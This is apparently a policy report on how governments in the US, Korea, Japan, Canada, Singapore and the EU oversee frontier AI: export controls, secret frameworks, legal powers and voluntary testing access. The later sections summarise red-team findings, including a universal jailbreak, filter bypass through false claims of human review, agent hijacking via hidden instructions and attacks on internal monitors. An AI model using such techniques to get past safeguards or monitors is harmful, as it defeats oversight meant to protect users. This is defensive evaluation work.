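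The Defense Department used its contracts to make a set of NIST security requirements binding on its suppliers. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, which sets out security requirements for organisations that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. The document did not bind any company by itself, but the department then wrote a clause into its contracts that gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to implement the requirements. Later it also made many of them score their own compliance, on a scale from minus 203 to 110.

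In January 2021 MorseCorp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MorseCorp did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that cheat the government. NIST had written the requirements, but the Defense Department made them a condition of the contract and the Justice Department pursued the company.

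NIST does not control which version of its documents other bodies enforce. When NIST published a new edition of 800-171 in May 2024, the Defense Department told its suppliers to keep following the old one.

Federal agencies face similar duties. The Commerce Secretary can make NIST's information security standards binding on them. In 2017, Trump ordered agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework, which remained voluntary for private companies.

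State legislators have begun to use NIST's AI documents too. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that find and address their own violations while substantially following NIST's risk framework for generative AI. The framework is voluntary, but a company that ignores it gives up a possible defence in court. *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* (Gross, 2025) reported that companies were already turning to NIST's guidelines for a common language because there were no federal AI rules.

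CAISI continues to write documents that others could adopt. NIST has published its practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The centre is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. A federal department could require its AI suppliers to follow the incident practices, much as the Defense Department did with 800-171. The department would first have to turn them into requirements that an inspector could check, since advice to respond "appropriately" is hard to enforce.

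The same approach could apply to interacting agents. CAISI could write a specification that requires payment agents to check for pending refunds before they reclaim money, and bank regulators with the necessary powers could then require banks to follow it. Retailers have no equivalent supervisor, so an online retailer could keep using a service agent that does not meet the specification unless its bank, a customer or a state legislature insisted on compliance.

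## How did the US government restrict AI models in 2026 without a regulator?

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its frontier models for all customers worldwide. No federal body was responsible for supervising AI, and NIST's statute gave it no power to stop a release. The department instead used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries.

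### Eighteen days in June

The two models, both just released, were Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful, and Fable 5, a toned-down version for the general public. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that no tester found a way to defeat them across the board. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that Fable had already been through the kind of voluntary testing that the institutes offer.

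Security researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a weakness in the safeguards. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and that the Commerce Department acted about a day later. An official told Axios that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

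Accounts of the cause differ. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

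In the letter, which reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic said he gave no details.

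The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Six days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

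Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by negotiating. According to Fortune (2026), its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials a few weeks after the company had filed confidentially to go public. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again that day.

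### Is a prompt an export?

The department had sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for something that previously required none. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

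A more basic doubt is whether letting foreigners use a model over the internet counts as an "export" at all. If Anthropic sent Fable's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an office in Paris, that would probably be an export. Giving them to a French engineer in California would probably count too, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". But a customer in Paris who asks Fable to draft an email only sends a prompt to a server and gets text back, without ever seeing the weights. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

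The government could reply that access lets people copy a model. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to copying ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reverse-engineer the controlled source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic less if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering.

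One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. Unless a court rejects its legal theory, the department could use it against any developer with foreign users.

A more conventional approach would have been to add the models to the government's published list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have added an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

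### What Executive Order 14409 says

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with sufficiently advanced cyber capabilities. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. They can also help officials choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft set the limit on government access at 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

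Trump's order gave the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the key decision of which models are covered, using a classified test. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, so the main civilian body for testing AI models has no defined role in the federal framework for testing them.

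CAISI may still matter in practice. When a member of Congress asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis before the June letter, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and pointed to CAISI. His answer does not confirm that CAISI supplied the analysis, but if it did, it has already provided the technical basis for a coercive order.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and elsewhere the order preserves departments' powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore demand an export licence without breaching the order. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not have relied on the word "voluntary" in court.

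### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. They would not tell reporters what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and only participating companies were to receive the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories outside the process complained. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

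Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published that day by the legal publication Lawfare. A licence is ordinarily a permission without which an activity is illegal, and no law requires American developers to get one before releasing a model to the public. Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that developers need permission anyway. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets the model early and tells companies when they may release it. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do.

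On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a general launch but changed its plans at the government's request. OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the broad launch.

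OpenAI might have agreed to wait even without the June letter, since companies often accommodate a government they want to work with. But about a week later Kessler connected the two policies himself. When asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that hears this from the official who runs export controls has good reason to treat the request as a requirement. Conner's description therefore seems fair for the largest American developers, but it rests on two cases from one summer, and the public does not know how often officials have asked for a delay since then.

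Conner lists three questions that secrecy leaves unanswered. The first is which models the framework covers. The NSA's threshold is classified, so a small company with a strong security tool may have to ask the government whether the framework applies to it. Officials discussed open-source models at the August meeting but have not said publicly how they would treat them.

It is also unclear who may read the framework. A company cannot study the terms before deciding whether to join, and outside researchers cannot check whether officials apply them evenly to rivals. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, and that outsiders would not see the reasons. He gives no evidence that this has happened.

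The last open question, whether developers may share models with foreign governments, matters most to the other institutes. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The White House's reported request in September caused AISI to lose its access for 17 days. If the framework contains a similar rule, British officials have no public text to consult or challenge.

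### A "morally binding" pact

The White House did publish its next agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and that Trump also posted it online as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments of those controls and to have an independent committee of each company's board review progress reports. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism.

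The promises address a real weakness, since the summer's incidents began before release, and a board committee with access to internal reports might notice such problems earlier than a government tester could. But if a company ignored its auditor, officials could not penalise it under the pact, and the public might never find out. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the pact as a step towards self-regulation but noted that questions remained unanswered. At the time of the signing, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

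### Speed and its price

The administration has a case for working this way. Models change faster than federal rules, and an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as a licence application can. In June this let officials act within about a day of hearing of a possible danger. They could also relax the restriction in stages, first for approved organisations and then for everyone. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI. Publishing a cyber threshold might also show adversaries what the NSA can measure, which is a reason for some secrecy.

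But officials can act quickly and still be held accountable afterwards. An English food officer who shuts a dangerous kitchen must apply to a court within three days to keep it closed. If the court is not satisfied that the risk was imminent, the council must compensate the owner.

Anthropic had no such hearing. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, who in this case was Kessler. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A court can still hear a claim that officials exceeded their powers, but a company that is quickly losing customers may not be able to wait for the ruling.

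The department also published no criteria. Anthropic says that the capability that prompted the order was widely available in other companies' models. If that is true, the government singled out one developer for a common weakness. Otherwise, it could have shown why Fable was different. The order easily aroused suspicion because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. CAISI might have offered a neutral account, but officials had told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

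The order was also poorly suited to the problem. The concern was a weakness in a safeguard, but the order restricted users by nationality. On paper, an American criminal could keep using Fable while a Canadian hospital could not. Export law let officials halt a service and threaten penalties, but it gave them no direct power to inspect the safeguard or order a repair, so they had to negotiate for the repair while the models stayed offline.

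Several of the critics accept that the government should be able to stop a model. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that it accepts such a power if officials follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Rasser proposes a statutory agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. He argues that the present system is easier to capture, because one private company's unverified claim can determine what the government does to another.

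Export controls would work even less well for interacting agents. In the case of the duplicate refunds, officials could have cut foreign users off from the model behind the shopping agent, and its developer might then have shut it down for everyone. That would have stopped the repeat orders, but also every other use of the model. The bank's one-hour rule would have stayed in place, so another late delivery could have caused the same problem.

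## What legal forms have Korea, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU chosen?

Neither the British nor the American institute has its own act, and neither can compel a developer to do anything. South Korea, by contrast, wrote its institute into a statute. Japan passed an AI law that contains no penalties. Canada's AI bill lapsed before it became law, and Singapore designated a university centre as its institute. The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same international network as these institutes, but since August 2026 it has also had the legal powers of a supervisor.

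### Korea's institute and the science ministry

The Korean government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the law that provides for it, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The government placed the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. After a visit, Jeong (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that the institute's staff test Korean and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by agents.

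South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 lets the science minister operate a safety institute but doesn't require it. Even so, this gives the institute a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI has. Its listed tasks are all research, support or cooperation, and include analysing risks, studying how to evaluate AI, helping with standards and working with other countries. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged the assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems after deployment and monitor their failures. The institute can already test a chatbot sold to the public, as anyone can, but it would need more authority to see a hospital's or a power company's records of AI failures.

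The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the coercive powers. Under Article 32, companies with the most heavily trained AI systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the minister. A decree limits this duty to systems that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and could broadly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reported that no Korean model had reached that computing threshold and that only a few American ones probably had. The duty therefore falls mainly on foreign developers, and the act requires the larger ones to appoint a representative in Korea.

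The ministry can open a fact-finding investigation if the minister suspects a breach or receives a complaint, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Ministry officials can demand documents and enter a company's offices, but the act does not expressly let them run their own tests on a model. If they find a breach, the minister can order the company to correct it or suspend the activity.

The maximum fine for disobeying is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about 13 seconds. Published summaries differ on what companies can be fined for. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three offences: failing to tell users that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying the minister's order. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*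 (2026), from the law firm Cooley, adds refusing a government inspection. If IAPP's list is complete, a developer could refuse an inspection without being fined, and could be fined for neglecting its safety duties only after it ignored an order from the minister.

These powers have mostly been on hold. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, covering investigations, corrective orders and fines. Park notes an exception for serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

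The institute still influences how the law will work. When the ministry divided up the writing of detailed guidelines, it assigned those on AI safety to the institute. The institute's researchers therefore help explain what developers must do, while ministry officials decide whether they have complied. NIST has a similar influence when another department turns NIST documents into requirements.

But only six of the institute's staff do technical evaluations of models, according to figures from a lawmaker's office reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국* (Kim, 2026). They have five servers with specialised AI chips, two of them rented, and the office doubts that this is enough to test the largest models properly. The institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won (about $6 million), roughly a fourteenth of AISI's.

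The lawmaker, Lee Jeong-heon of the governing Democratic Party, partly blames the institute's place inside ETRI for its difficulty recruiting experts and evaluating models independently. He wants the assembly to amend the act so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments. As with Britain's Climate Change Committee, independence alone would not give the institute any power over developers.

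Other amendments would extend the law's reach. Members of the assembly proposed nine in the six weeks to early August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when those agents connect to outside systems. The second bill comes closer to the problem of interacting agents than any of the ten gaps that the House of Commons committee identified in British law. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (Lee, 2026) reported that a government study group began drafting clauses for a revised act in September, with agents among the new topics under review.

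Large new powers seem unlikely in the short term. On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted the principle that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim, 2026). The council wants to clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for cases where AI misuse threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. It also wants separate legislation for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover.

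The act also has a weakness that matters for agent ecosystems. Park says the ministry used its detailed rules to exempt businesses that only use AI in their own work, and moved many of their duties to the companies that develop or distribute it. Developers therefore have to protect business customers who often have more control than they do over how a system operates. In the earlier example of the duplicate refunds, the shop and the bank set the conflicting rules, and both might count as users. If so, the ministry's investigators would have to start with the companies that supplied the models and the shopping app.

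### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's government set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that advises on cyber security. Several ministries guide the institute's work. It publishes guides to evaluating AI and to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and it works with institutes abroad. It has no power to require developers to take part in tests.

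Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The act mainly encourages people to develop and use AI. The government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, includes the aim "to be the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

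The same summary states that businesses "shall cooperate" with the government's measures, but the act contains no penalty for refusing. The act also directs the government to look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to respond with guidance and advice. A new headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates policy and can ask others for documents. Japan is therefore still on the bottom rung of the ladder of powers.

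The duty may influence companies more in practice than this suggests. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal advice, called administrative guidance, and companies with ongoing ties to a ministry often follow it. But Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company worse for declining, and an American developer with few staff in Tokyo may feel less need to please a ministry.

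The act does not mention the institute, so its place in the agency still depends on a government decision. In June 2026 the OECD policy register's entry on the law, *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), still described it as promoting AI without strict regulation and encouraging voluntary action.

Japan is instead putting money into its institute. According to the Korean lawmaker's figures, which are second-hand for Japan, the institute had 31 staff in September 2026, with plans for 60 by the end of the year and eventually about 200. The same figures put its funding at more than 80 billion won (over $50 million) after an extra budget. Korea has six people who can test a model and a ministry with legal powers. If Japan's plans hold, it will have many more capable testers but no power to compel access.

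### Canada after its AI bill lapsed

Canada's government launched its AI Safety Institute within its innovation department in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute is abbreviated CAISI, like the American centre. It funds research through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, and works with the National Research Council on projects that the government directs. This lets it draw on some of Canada's best-known AI researchers, but research grants do not include a right to inspect companies.

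At the time, Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a wider bill on privacy. The act would have let a minister demand a company's records, order an audit, and stop the use of a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that broke its main duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, and more for the worst offences. The minister could also have appointed a senior official from the department as AI and data commissioner to help enforce the act.

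Canada's bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, less than two months after the institute opened. The bill would have given the powers to the minister and the commissioner rather than the institute, because ministers had introduced it more than two years before the institute existed. According to Park, Korea's legislators borrowed the term "high-impact AI" from the bill for their own law.

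The institute therefore has no basis in statute. Canada's privacy commissioner can investigate how AI companies handle personal information, and other regulators can act within their own fields, but the institute cannot use their powers.

### Singapore's university centre

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, had helped fund the centre since 2022. The centre's researchers study how to test AI and make it safer, and they represent Singapore in joint work with other institutes. They are legally employed by a university, so companies have no special legal duty to answer their questions.

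IMDA, which works beside the centre, has its own enforcement powers, but they come from laws on telecoms, broadcasting and online content. The data protection commission, which is part of IMDA, can also fine companies that misuse personal data. Singapore has no general AI act for either to enforce. Park classes Singapore among the countries that adapt existing rules to particular uses of AI instead of applying one set of rules to all uses.

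On AI itself, IMDA mostly publishes advice. In January 2026 it issued a voluntary framework for AI agents, which recommends that companies limit what an agent can access and make particular people answerable for what it does. The framework is for businesses that deploy agents as well as developers, which makes it unusually relevant to a market of interacting agents.

Existing regulators could solve part of the refund problem without an AI law. Singapore's central bank also supervises banks, so it could make the bank change its one-hour rule, but the shop has no such supervisor.

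### What the EU AI Office can enforce

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its staff test models and advise on risks, as the institutes do, but they also enforce the 2024 AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

Since August 2025, those developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The act presumes such a risk if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of Korea's threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026.

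Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's model can break into other companies' systems and that the developer has not dealt with the risk. The case could then proceed as follows:

1. The Commission requests documents and other information about the model.
2. If these are not enough to settle the matter, or if the danger could affect the EU as a whole, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It must first consult a board of the member states. It can demand access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code.
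3. The office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make such a promise binding.
4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the act or reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

Companies must comply with these demands, even though the act calls most of them "requests". The Commission can fine a developer that withholds information, denies access or ignores a required measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 75,000 times Korea's. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

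These powers cover nearly the whole ladder, but the AI Office does not license models, so developers do not need its approval before a release. The act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It might therefore not have covered the escapes of summer 2026 if the developer had never offered the model in Europe. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

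In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Park describes it as an attempt to simplify the law and postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It would also have made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

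The original act already lets the AI Office supervise an agent if the same company made both the agent and its model. When a shop or a bank builds an agent on another company's model, national authorities are generally responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model. An agent that handles refunds for shoes is unlikely to count as high-risk, so few of the act's duties would apply to it. In the refund example, the AI Office could obtain records from all three model developers but would still have no power over the bank's one-hour rule.

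The AI Office is not independent of the Commission either. The act defines the office as a function of the Commission and gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the office. The Commission is led by political appointees and also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are. These appointees might hesitate to approve a large fine during a trade dispute, even if the office's evaluators had found a clear breach.

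### Who holds the powers?

The table compares the five bodies as of late 2026. It covers powers over AI companies, whether or not the institute itself can use them.

| Institute or office | Host | Statute | Compulsory information | Compulsory access | Sanctions | Who wields them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | AI Basic Act, which provides for the institute | Yes | Offices and records; no express power to test models | Corrective and suspension orders; fines up to 30 million won; mostly on hold in 2026 | Science minister |
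| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | AI Promotion Act, which does not mention the institute | Duty to cooperate, without a penalty | No | None | No one |
| Canada | Federal innovation department | None for AI; the bill lapsed | Only under other laws | Only under other laws | Only under other laws | Privacy commissioner and other regulators |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | None for AI | Only under other laws | Only under other laws | Only under other laws | IMDA, the central bank and other regulators |
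| EU | European Commission | AI Act, which provides for the office | Yes | Yes, including to models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission, through the AI Office |

None of the four institutes outside the EU can compel a company to do anything. Korea is the only one of those countries whose AI statute gives officials coercive powers, and those powers belong to the ministry. Canada's draft law would have done much the same. Two cases are thin evidence for a general rule, but legislators tend to give the power to punish to a minister or regulator who must answer to them, and ETRI's researchers are not civil servants.

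Korea could change its arrangement without an entirely new law. Article 39 of the AI Basic Act covers the "delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026, English version). The ministry might use it to give the institute more of the technical work in an investigation, such as examining an agent's logs, while still deciding itself whether to issue an order or a fine.

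The formal powers in the EU also belong to a political executive. The main difference from Korea is that the EU's evaluators work inside the body that enforces the law, so they can ask for access to a model under threat of a fine. Korea's evaluators work in a separate laboratory and would have to persuade the ministry to act.

In this respect AISI is closer to the AI Office than to the Korean institute, because AISI's civil servants could use any powers that Parliament gave to a minister. Singapore would have a harder task, because it would have to give a regulator's powers to university researchers or move them into a regulator.

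## What has voluntary access given the institutes, and what has it withheld?

Voluntary access has let AISI and CAISI test many of the leading American models, sometimes before release and with the safeguards switched off. Developers have fixed flaws the testers found. But developers decide which models the institutes see, and in September 2026 the White House influenced that decision too.

### Who gives access, and how much

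CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. On its blog, the AI Security Institute has announced work with four of the five, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It has not announced any work with xAI, though it may have unpublished agreements.

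By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one model can go through several evaluations.

How much a tester can learn depends on the access the developer gives. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. If she uses the public version, the model's filters will block many of her requests, so she will mostly learn how good the filters are. With the filters off, she can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. If the developer also explains how the filters work, she can search for weak points much faster. To learn how the company's own staff use the model, she would need internal records.

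CAISI often gets access to much more than the public version of a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government can take part. AISI has also tested some of the companies' internal defences, and in July 2026 it described its attacks on the monitors that frontier developers use internally.

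Although the access is deep, companies grant it at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. An institute that has tested one of a developer's models therefore has no assurance of access to the next.

### Flaws found and fixed

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Testers got harmful requests past the filters by adding false claims of human review, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards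 in response, instead of just blocking that one method.

In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts for its user. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, they could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers appear to have found the flaws shortly after launch, but they had used early access to learn how the product worked.

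The next month, OpenAI launched GPT-5 while it was still fixing a problem that AISI had reported. AISI had found several jailbreaks, one of which got past every layer of protection. The test was useful to OpenAI, but AISI could not make the company finish the fix before launch.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations. Safeguards also appear to have improved. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours on later generations of models. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The developers' own engineers were presumably responsible for much of this improvement, and AISI's figures cannot separate their contribution from the institute's.

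In all of these cases, developers repaired safeguards or the software around a model, but none cancelled a release because a government tester objected. A clean test result also doesn't rule out weaknesses. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers reportedly found a weakness in them.

### Late, partial and missing tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report in April and a longer one later that month, which still did not name the outside testers. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how outsiders, including governments, helped them assess risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that AISI was among the outside testers of its models.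 Part of the dispute was about documentation, which mattered because the public could not tell from Google's reports whether a government had tested the model before launch.

Even when an institute tests a model on time, the public may learn the results late. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model came out in October 2024. Their report on OpenAI's o1 came out about two weeks after the model's December launch. In 2026 AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks 25 days after OpenAI released the model. A delay can give a developer time to fix a problem before attackers read about it, but it also leaves the first customers to choose a model without seeing the results. CAISI's results have been even harder to find since June, when officials told it to pause its public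 reports.

The most serious gap in access began on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, so it had not lost access to every developer's models.

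Anthropic's model did receive some outside testing. The company's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, cites tests by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold to the public with stricter safeguards. AISI's staff could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but its filters would have blocked some of the cyber and biological work that AISI most wanted to measure.

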